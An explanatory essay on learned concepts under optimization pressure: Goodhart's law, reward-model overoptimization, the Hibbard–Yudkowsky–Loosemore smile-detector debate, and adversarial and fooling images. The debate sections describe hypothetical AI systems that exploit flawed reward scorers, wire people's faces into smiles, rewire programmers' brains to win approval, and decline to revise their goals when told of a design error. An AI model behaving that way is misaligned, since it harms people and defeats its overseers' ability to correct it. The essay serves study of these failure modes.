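# Fuzzy Learned Concepts under Strong Optimization: Sensible Generalization or Exploited Boundaries

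## What a fuzzy learned concept is, and what it means to optimize against one

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Engineers use such networks for categories that nobody can define exactly, such as cats, smiling faces, or answers that people like. They give the network many examples and adjust the connections until its outputs match them. The result is a learned concept, which is fuzzy in the sense that it has no written definition and an input can fit it more or less well.

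Engineers mostly use learned concepts for routine tasks, such as sorting photographs, but they can also search for the input that scores highest on one. Researchers disagree about whether such a search will find an excellent example of the concept or something strange that scores well only because no training example determined how to score it. This matters in practice because developers tune chatbots in much this way, searching for answers that a reward model (a learned concept of what people prefer) rates highly.

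### Graded categories

Human concepts mostly come in degrees too. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued from years of experiments that most categories have no clear-cut boundaries. An old tradition in Western philosophy had held that a category is defined by conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. Rosch argued that people instead have clear cases of a category, which she called prototypes. A robin is a clear case of a bird. A penguin is also a bird, but English speakers may say it is "technically" a bird, which would be odd to say of a robin.

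People agree closely about which members of a category are good examples, even when they dispute its boundaries. Rosch and Mervis noted in 1975 that people rate this reliably and that the ratings predict their performance in other tasks. People confirm faster that a good example belongs to its category, name it sooner when listing members, and learn it earlier as children. Rosch explained how people manage without boundaries by using an image from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which two neighbours know whose land they are standing on although nobody has marked the exact line between the plots. This works in ordinary life, but it would stop working if one neighbour tried to build as close to the line as he could.

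Rosch found that a prototypical member shares many attributes with other members of its own category and few with members of rival categories. In natural categories these two properties go together so strongly that she thought it artificial to design experiments to determine which one makes a member prototypical. Psychologists had a separate measure for each. The *cue validity* of an attribute is the probability that a thing belongs to the category, given that it has the attribute, so it falls when the attribute also appears in other categories. Amos Tversky's measure picks out the member with the highest total similarity to the rest of its own category, without considering rival categories. The two measures agree about familiar cases such as robins and penguins, but they may differ on things nobody has encountered.

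Rosch also warned against reading too much into prototypes. They are facts about people's judgments, and they rule out some theories of how a mind stores a category but don't establish which one is right. Likewise, two neural networks can grade every familiar bird alike and still differ in what they have stored, and the difference may not show until someone tries an unfamiliar input.

### Concepts spread over many units

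The idea that a network of simple units could hold graded concepts owes much to the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with such networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for a network to represent things. The straightforward way is local, where each thing has its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, which also take part in the patterns for other things. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, also represented concepts as distributed patterns.

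Distributed patterns generalize without any added mechanism. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so its estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes cancel the effect in the units that all apes share, and the liking stays attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues called this generalization automatic and thought it normally helpful, since people also reason from one ape to another. It is an early source of the view that learned concepts extend sensibly.

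A network that stores memories in this way also settles into some stable patterns of activity that nobody stored, which are by-products of storing several others. In the same chapter, Hinton and colleagues call these patterns confabulations and remark that the subject may be unable to tell one from a real memory. The overlap that lets the network apply knowledge about chimpanzees to gorillas can therefore also lead it to give firm answers that nobody taught it.

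### Scorers and generators

A network can represent a concept as a *scorer* or a *generator*. A scorer takes an input and returns a number for how well it fits the concept, as when a classifier gives a photograph a 97% chance of showing a cat. A generator produces new examples that resemble its training data, such as new pictures of cats. The same kind of network can do either job. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used versions of the language model GPT-3 for both. One wrote answers, and another, with an added output that returns a single number, graded them.

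Classifiers and generators differ in what counts as success in training. A classifier of cats and dogs succeeds if it separates the cats from the dogs. If the training set contains no television static, the score the classifier would give static doesn't affect its success. A generator has to match the whole distribution of its examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats generative modelling as this kind of matching. If a generator assigns probabilities, they add up to one, so any probability it gives to static leaves less for cats.

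### Inside and outside the examples

A learned concept is most reliable near the examples it was learned from. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, a network *interpolates* when an input is similar to its training data, and it generally performs well. It *extrapolates* when the input is dissimilar, and failure is then "almost guaranteed".

"Similar" is hard to define precisely. On the usual geometric definition, a new point is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the known points, the region inside a sheet stretched tightly around all of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, on this definition, nearly every new input is an extrapolation once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. For points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions,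 the number of examples needed to enclose a new one grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Even a tiny photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, yet image classifiers do well on new photographs.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the last layer before the output, most new test inputs do lie in the hull of the training inputs. Balestriero and colleagues had also looked inside a network and found little interpolation even in 30 dimensions, so the two results are in some tension. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. It therefore seems more useful to call an input an extrapolation when it lies far from the training examples as the network encodes them.

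How a network behaves far from its training data depends on its design. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type that divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a straight-line rule within each. More data in an area lets training place the boundaries between regions there more accurately. But the outermost regions have no outer edge, so their slopes continue indefinitely. Matthias Hein and coworkers had already shown that this can make a classifier arbitrarily confident far from all the data.

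Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a small example of why better fitting does not fix this. They trained a network on the sine wave between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% on the training stretch and 155.9% beyond it. An identical network that received sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x* had an error of 0.3% on both stretches, though supplying sin *x* comes close to giving it the answer. Infinitely many rules fit the same stretch of data but differ beyond it. For example, a certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within 1.1% of the sine wave on the training stretch and then diverges sharply. Data from that stretch alone cannot reliably determine which continuation is right, so the network's built-in assumptions determine which one it follows. This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute,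 because a network can fail badly outside its training data, but one whose assumptions happen to match the world can extrapolate almost perfectly.

### Three ways to search

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a search selects for a high score. The simplest way to apply it is gradient ascent on an input. An engineer starts with a photograph, computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the score, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nothing in the procedure keeps the result close to a real photograph. A similar method produces adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people see no relevant difference, but the classifier now misclassifies them.

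Best-of-*n* sampling is a gentler search. The engineer draws *n* outputs from a generator and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. The selected output is always one the generator could have produced without the search, though perhaps very rarely.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, which is called the *policy* in this setting. The generator produces outputs, the scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The next round starts from the altered generator, so small changes can add up to a large one. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original generator. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the penalty is a constant times the logarithm of the output's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the original.

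The average of that logarithm over the new generator's outputs is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a search has moved from its starting distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best of *n*, the formula is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats as an upper bound. Choosing the better of two samples moves the distribution by at most 0.19 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 moves it by about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did, moves it by only about 10.

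KL divergence works for comparing weak and strong optimization pressure within one method, but it works poorly for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best of *n* for a similar change in score. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which increases the divergence, while a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

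How hard developers can usefully optimize against a scorer also depends on how much data it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies an idealized case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the scorer learns from pairwise comparisons. It shows that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the budget requires roughly squaring that number.

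### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the underlying problem before computer scientists did. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s.

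Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. Causal and adversarial Goodhart arise when someone's actions disturb the link between the measure and the goal, while regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection on the measure.

In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. If goal and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores 4 points above average on the measure is expected to be only 2 points above average on the goal. This is fairly harmless because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a higher score still means higher expected quality, however far the search goes.

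Extremal Goodhart, the dangerous case, occurs when the highest values of the measure lie in a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the scorer learns to reward length, and a search then pushes length past the point where it adds any quality. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relation can fail. It may have been a simplification that was good enough over the observed range, as a straight line is for a short piece of a curve. Or the underlying relation may itself change outside that range, as when wind speed depends on height one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another way above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation,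 and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search scales up.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur between the measure and the goal (the tails of the discrepancy).

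In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people extend the argument to an AI with slightly wrong values. Two measures of value may agree within a limited range of options but diverge in the far larger range that extreme optimization searches. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the measures diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that the stock examples of a slight error, such as a future without boredom, are slight errors of a rather special kind.

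### An example with two bell curves

A scorer can rank examples differently from how typical they are, even if it contains no error. Suppose two equally common classes lie along a line, each a bell curve of variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. The best possible classifier compares how probable a point *x* is under each class. Apart from a constant that both classes share, the logarithm of the density is −(*x* − 1)²/2 for the right-hand class and −(*x* + 1)²/2 for the left-hand one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the classifier's log-odds, 2*x*, which is the logarithm of the odds that the point belongs to the right-hand class.

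| Position *x* | Log-odds | Probability of right-hand class | Density of that class, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The most typical member of the right-hand class sits at *x* = 1 and gets a probability of only 0.88. A point at *x* = 10 gets almost exactly 1, although the class practically never produces such a point. The classifier is correct, because if a point at 10 did come from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from the right-hand one. But how likely a point is to belong to one class rather than the other is different from how good an example of that class it is, so the probability need not peak at the prototype. In Rosch's terms, the classifier's output is cue validity, while the density of the class behaves more like Tversky's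 similarity to fellow members.

How far *x* moves depends heavily on the kind of search. The log-odds have a slope of 2 everywhere, so gradient ascent on them with a step size of 0.1 goes from the prototype to *x* = 10 in 45 steps and keeps going. Gradient ascent on the density stops at *x* = 1. Best of *n*, with samples from the right-hand class, reaches about *x* = 4.2 for *n* = 1,000 and would need about 10¹⁹ samples to reach 10. Reinforcement learning that starts from the same bell curve would keep shifting it to the right as long as training continued, unless a penalty limited the shift.

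The training classes also matter. Suppose an engineer adds a third, equally common class for "anything else", modelled as a broad bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The ideal probability of the right-hand class now peaks near *x* = 1.65 and is practically zero at *x* = 10. The best-scoring point is still slightly exaggerated, on the far side of the prototype from the rival class, but it is a recognizable member of the right-hand class.

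### Two views of what a strong search finds

On the sensible-generalization view, a network that has seen enough varied examples learns much the same regularities as people, and these extend to new cases because the network's patterns overlap. A stronger search should then find clearer examples of the concept, or at worst stop finding better ones.

On the exploited-boundary view, the examples define a concept only for cases similar to them, and the highest-scoring cases are usually different. As the search gets stronger, the score should keep rising, while the quality people wanted rises for a time, levels off and then falls.

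## The smiling-face detector: Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Loosemore

The two views were first debated over a hypothetical machine. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, described how people might live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted written laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them as a lawyer does. He preferred to give the machines good motives. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour led to it.

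The plan amounts to training a scorer, freezing it, and letting a much more capable system optimize against it. Hibbard warned that a machine built to maximize average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he wanted it to consider health, wealth and predicted future happiness as well. But he did not discuss inputs that the recognizer might misjudge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), used the plan as an example of failure in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence motivated by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In an email to Hibbard on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky explained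 why nobody would notice the fault in time. A weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers cannot mark one as wrong. Once the machine can make them, their vast number outweighs the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard had already objected to the draft in an email of 5 June. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that Yudkowsky should not assume one that fails at distinctions "trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky wrote a longer essay criticizing that phrase.

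### The argument of *Magical Categories*

*Magical Categories* (2008) begins with a story that Yudkowsky says may not be true. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky concludes that success in training does not guarantee success on new cases if they come from even a slightly different context.

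He then counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept that sorts images into smiles and non-smiles must classify every one of them, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of the number of images. Each labelled example eliminates half of the remaining concepts. After a million examples, half of those left still classify any given new image as a smile, and half classify it as a non-smile. How the network classifies a new image therefore depends on its built-in assumptions, which researchers call its *inductive bias*.

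Yudkowsky applies this to smiles by imagining training data with a few smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. A rule that counts the molecular smileys as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit the training data perfectly. Telling a smiley from a smiling person is easy because the images differ, but this does not settle which of them belongs in the category, since nothing in an image marks it as a positive example.

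Yudkowsky argues that people find the answer obvious because they know what the category is for. Someone sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley because he does not want a machine to make such things, and that judgment draws on values that played no part in labelling the photographs. Yudkowsky calls this an "unnatural category", one whose boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values. He compares it to life support, which raises moral questions that nobody could learn to answer from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece.

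Yudkowsky finds two mistakes in Hibbard's reasoning. People underestimate how complicated their concepts are, because they work out the hard cases unconsciously. They also assume that an intelligent machine would reject whatever looks stupid to them. The real difficulty, he says, lies in communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good", which no training data can fully specify. (His essay *Value is Fragile* makes a broader version of this claim, and Katja Grace answered it using computer-generated faces.)

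The counting argument is correct, but it doesn't show whether a real classifier would agree with humans about molecular smileys. A learner that gave equal weight to every possible concept would guess at random on every new photograph, including ordinary ones. Real classifiers do much better, so their inductive bias must already match human categories to some extent, but that match may not extend to molecular smileys. Yudkowsky made the point more carefully in his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, where he wrote that even after a million training cases, one cannot take for granted that the simplest boundary around the positive cases will exclude every molecular smiley a machine could engineer. That seems right, because a search needs to find only one that the boundary fails to exclude.

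The essay describes a second disaster, which does not depend on a misplaced boundary. Yudkowsky says that even if Hibbard taught a machine exactly which facial expressions he would call smiles, it would seem to work at first, then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies once it was powerful enough. These would be smiles in Hibbard's sense, so the concept would have generalized perfectly, but a smile is only a sign of what he wanted. Better training on smiles might therefore prevent the molecular smileys but not the wired faces.

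### Hibbard's answer

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He also noted that even simple networks can learn that distinction.

Yudkowsky's email of 12 June 2006 already contained the imaginary training data, and Hibbard replied three days later with a stronger argument based on human agreement. He argued that people classify things similarly enough to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine, rewarded for classifying as people do, would learn to agree with them wherever they agree among themselves. People agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. This is a good answer to the smiley in particular, because "human" is a much clearer category than "smile", and a recognizer that requires a living human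 would reject both the smiley and the Mona Lisa.

By then Hibbard had also given up on a fixed recognizer. Under his 2004 proposal, the machine would keep relearning who is human and who is happy, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. This addresses the complaint that correction comes too late, but it makes the machine's judgment partly circular. If the machine ever counted something else as a person, such as the molecular loudspeakers Yudkowsky imagined chirping "Yes! Good job!", that thing's approval would confirm the mistake.

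In an email of 7 June, Hibbard had asked for a fairer test, with a machine that met six conditions. For example, it would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Most of the conditions close particular loopholes without affecting how the machine learns its categories. The one condition about classification requires the machine to recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human, which assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

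### Knowing, acting and deferring

This exchange mixed three questions. The first is whether the system can tell a smiley face from a real smile. The second is whether the component that drives its actions makes that distinction. The third is whether anything makes the system defer to its understanding if that conflicts with its motives.

Both men answered yes to the first question. Yudkowsky wrote on 12 June that a superintelligence, or even an ordinary network, could trivially tell the two apart. Hibbard's charge of contradiction therefore holds only if the part of the machine that understands people also chooses its goals. His 2001 plan separates these functions, since simple machines learn to recognize happiness and more complex machines inherit the result. A complex machine could later come to understand happiness very well and use that understanding to predict what people will say,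 but still choose its actions by the old recognizer's score.

In his email of 6 June, Yudkowsky argued against expecting such a machine to notice the error and correct it. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so there is no second mind inside that reads the program and rejects it if it does the wrong thing. *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) makes the same point using David Hume's observation that statements about how things are do not by themselves settle how they ought to be. An agent's goals contain information that is absent from its beliefs, so improving the beliefs need not improve the goals. This shows that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, but not that this will happen. An engineer could try to build a machine whose goals refer to its own best understanding of what people want.

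Hibbard later attempted something of this kind in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book on which he listed MIRI as one of his affiliations. He conceded that his 2001 proposal might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness, and he proposed having present people judge the future instead. In his notation, *u*(*s*, *t*) is the value that a person, as they are at time *s*, gives to the world at time *t*. A machine that maximizes *u*(*t*, *t*) can gain by altering future people, because they rate their own world. Hibbard's machine would maximize *u*(now, *t*), the value present people give to the future, so altering future people would not change the judges. It would learn a detailed model of each person, show that model a simulated scene from the future, get a rating between 0 and 1, and maximize the average.

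This removes one incentive to tamper with people. But the ratings come from learned models that rate only a short interval of each possible future. A strong search might find futures that look delightful for a few minutes, or scenes that a model rates very differently from the person it represents. The design now relies on a model of human judgment instead of a face recognizer to withstand the search, and although that model is a much better scorer, it is still learned.

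### Loosemore's swarm

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and tried to explain why the disaster stories had seemed plausible. The nanny in his title comes from a related story, in which a machine told to maximize human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He remarked that if a person proposed this, most of us would question their sanity.

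Loosemore thought that the people who told such stories were picturing one kind of machine, which he called *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores knowledge as symbols for identifiable things in the world, which it combines logically into statements with a degree of truth. It is guided by explicit goal statements and a formula that assigns a number to every state of the world, and it tries to maximize the expected number. If one goal statement is wrong, no other part of the machine compensates for the error.

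Loosemore contrasted this with *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*, which he based on the connectionist models of the 1980s. Such a system consists of many small elements, most of which mean nothing on their own. Weak constraints link them, and each element keeps adjusting its state to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can, so the others can outweigh any single constraint. Loosemore expected the system's motives to work the same way, with a large amount of context influencing every choice. He pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with general human abilities, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were already swarm relaxation systems.

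A simple example shows why weak constraints might help. Suppose a machine judges whether someone is happy using a hundred constraints on the person's voice, health, friendships, stated wishes and so on, each worth at most one point. A contented person satisfies 90 of them. A molecular smiley satisfies perhaps two, both about the shape of a mouth. A machine that looked only at mouths would rate the person and the smiley equally, but one that used all hundred constraints would rate the person far higher.

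How well this holds up under a strong search depends on whether the constraints fail together. Suppose a strange input has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly satisfying any given constraint. If the hundred constraints fail independently, the chance that it satisfies at least 90 is about 6 in 10^78, and no search by random sampling would find such an input. Now suppose the constraints come in ten groups of ten, and each group depends on a single learned feature, so its ten constraints fail together or not at all. The chance rises to about 1 in 110 million, and a large computer search could find such an input. Concepts in a distributed representation normally share features in this way.

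Loosemore's contrast also fits the smile detector less well than he suggests. The suspect component in Yudkowsky's story is a neural network, which is already a distributed system, and Loosemore's definition allows a logical AI to use one for vision. His argument needs the rest of the machine's knowledge to affect its motives, so that its knowledge of people can override the detector. That would be a real safeguard, but it depends on how engineers connect the parts. Today's chatbots also combine features that he kept apart, since they are distributed networks that developers tune to raise a single number from a reward model.

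### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore's most serious charge was that the stories assume a *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, under which a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts apply to the world only loosely, that its probabilities may contain errors, and that it has to cut searches short. The story works only if the machine, told by its programmers that the plan with the jars came from a design error, would answer "I don't care." Loosemore thought this contradiction too blatant for any coherent intelligence to tolerate. He predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the problem and rebuild itself as a swarm system.

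His argument conflates doubt about facts with doubt about goals. A machine that maximizes a smile detector's output has good reason to check whether a plan will raise that output. But knowing that it can be wrong gives it no reason to doubt that the output is worth raising, unless it is designed to treat the detector as evidence about something else, such as what the programmers meant. People show the same pattern. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection, since an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. People who know this still enjoy artificial sweeteners, and we don't consider that a logical contradiction.

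The predicted self-repair has the same weakness. A machine would rewrite its motives only if its present motives favoured doing so, and a machine that maximizes smiles would expect fewer smiles if it adopted a different goal. The repair therefore works only for a machine already built to respect its programmers' intentions.

Loosemore makes a good point about *checking code*, a part of the program that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought such code an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. Yudkowsky's example concerns an instruction to produce as much agreement as possible, not a rule that blocks action until the programmers agree. For such a rule to work,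 the machine would still have to recognize which actions require permission and describe its plans honestly. But the rule gives a concrete way for a system to defer, and Yudkowsky's argument does not rule it out.

### Language models and the molecular smiley

By the 2020s people could test the case on real systems. One reader of *Magical Categories* asked a language model about the molecular smileys, and it classified them correctly. He took this as evidence against the essay's claim that training data could not fully convey the boundaries of such categories. He thought the huge number of possible concepts did not matter, because networks have a better inductive bias than Yudkowsky expected.

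Critics also point out that Yudkowsky's essay mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and that networks have since learned to play strong chess and Go from game records and self-play. But the rules of those games determine who has won, however strange the position, and no comparable rules exist for human happiness.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the danger is that it won't care. A model tuned to please human raters would give the right answer whatever drives its behaviour. Such a model need not be pursuing high ratings at all, as Alex Turner argues in his account of values. Yudkowsky's critics answer that the essay describes the central problem as communication, which suggests he did expect the machine to fail to learn the category itself. Both sides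 can quote him, because he granted that a machine could tell the two things apart but denied that intelligence alone would make it classify them as people wish.

Heylighen goes further than most of the critics. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because the text they learn from contains both, so intelligence and values are not separate in them. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate a complete formula for value in an open world, which would rule out the single-minded maximizers of the stories. He accepts, though, that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is a real problem. A search can exploit a flawed scorer without evaluating every possibility, because it only has to find something that scores higher than what people wanted.

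The language models' answers matter most for the second question, about the component that drives action. Hibbard's plan requires a good recognizer of happiness before the machine becomes powerful, and in 2008 it was far from clear that anyone could build one. An engineer today can use a language model as the scorer, and it will reject the molecular smiley when asked. But the debate has been online since 2006, so the model's training data probably includes this case, and a person chose the case and described it in words. A harder test would be to run a strong search for whatever the model scores as happiest, and then ask people whether they agree.

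## Image classifiers: adversarial examples and fooling images

Researchers ran this kind of test on image classifiers years before capable language models existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose another class. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the changes. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, the network classified a variety of altered photographs as ostriches.

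### How an adversarial example is made

Szegedy and colleagues started with an image *x* and a wrong class *l*, then searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the network assign *x* + *r* to *l* while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact smallest change is hard for a deep network, so they used gradients to approximate it. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

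Random changes do far less damage than changes found by search. When the same researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes found by search reduced the accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large. The researchers guessed that adversarial examples, like the rational numbers, are so rare that a random draw almost never hits one, yet are present near almost every point.

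Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method. In training, engineers measure a network's error with a loss *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), which is high when the network with weights *θ* gives the correct answer *y* a low probability for the image *x*. They compute how the loss depends on each weight and adjust the weights to lower it. The attack uses the same calculation on the pixels and adjusts them to raise the loss. The change to the image is

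*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

The gradient ∇ₓ *J* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by exactly *ε*, the bound on the change. An *ε* of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, classified an image. On handwritten digits with an *ε* of 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks use *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps of this kind and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds the bound. This is usually stronger than a single step.

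Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digits in two and trained networks on each half. Enlarged versions of the changes designed for one network made a network trained on the other half misclassify up to 50% of the digits, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. The quirks of a single network therefore can't fully explain adversarial examples.

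### Fooling images

A search can also begin without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random, and kept the new version for any class where it scored higher than the stored image. For handwritten digits, each run produced an unrecognizable image for every digit within 50 generations, and the classifier gave these images at least 99.99% confidence.

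A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool when the algorithm altered individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers then switched to a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. The median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, but most of the images still looked nothing like their class. People had used the same kind of program to breed recognizable objects on a website called PicBreeder, where they chose the images they liked best in each generation. The program could therefore draw such objects, and the results differed because the classifier did the selecting instead of people.

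The images still had some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. People could often see the connection once they knew the label. Nguyen and colleagues explained that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a typical member of the class. In Rosch's terms, it collects attributes with high cue validity. Repeating an attribute also helped, since removing some copies usually lowered the image's score slightly.

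The search was less successful for cats and dogs than for other classes. One possible explanation is that ImageNet has many breeds of each, so an image has to score high for a Japanese spaniel and low for the closely related Blenheim spaniel. The researchers also considered that the network may have learned cats and dogs better because it had seen more of them. If the first explanation is right, nearby rival classes restrict a search, as the "anything else" class did in the example with bell curves.

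One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. With digits, 15 rounds of this did not help, because evolution found new fooling images every time. With photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of the drawing program, and a search that produced images in a different style might avoid detection.

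Evolution also proved unnecessary for making fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. It gave more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of them, and its average confidence on these mistakes was 93%. To get a particular class from a classifier of small colour photographs, they started with random noise and took a single gradient step towards that class, which worked 75% of the time on average. Fooling images of this kind are evidently common, unlike the rare pockets Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

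### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that some of this follows from the network's design. A ReLU, the usual unit in image classifiers at the time, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Networks of these units have the straight-line regions that Rocha and colleagues described, including outermost regions that extend infinitely.

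Multiplying every pixel of an image by a growing number *α* eventually moves the image into an outermost region, where it stays. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. If the score for "cat" rises by 3 for each unit of *α* and the score for "dog" by 1, the gap grows by 2 per unit. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the odds of cat over dog grow like *e*^(2*α*), and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem covers almost every starting image, provided no two classes have identical slopes.

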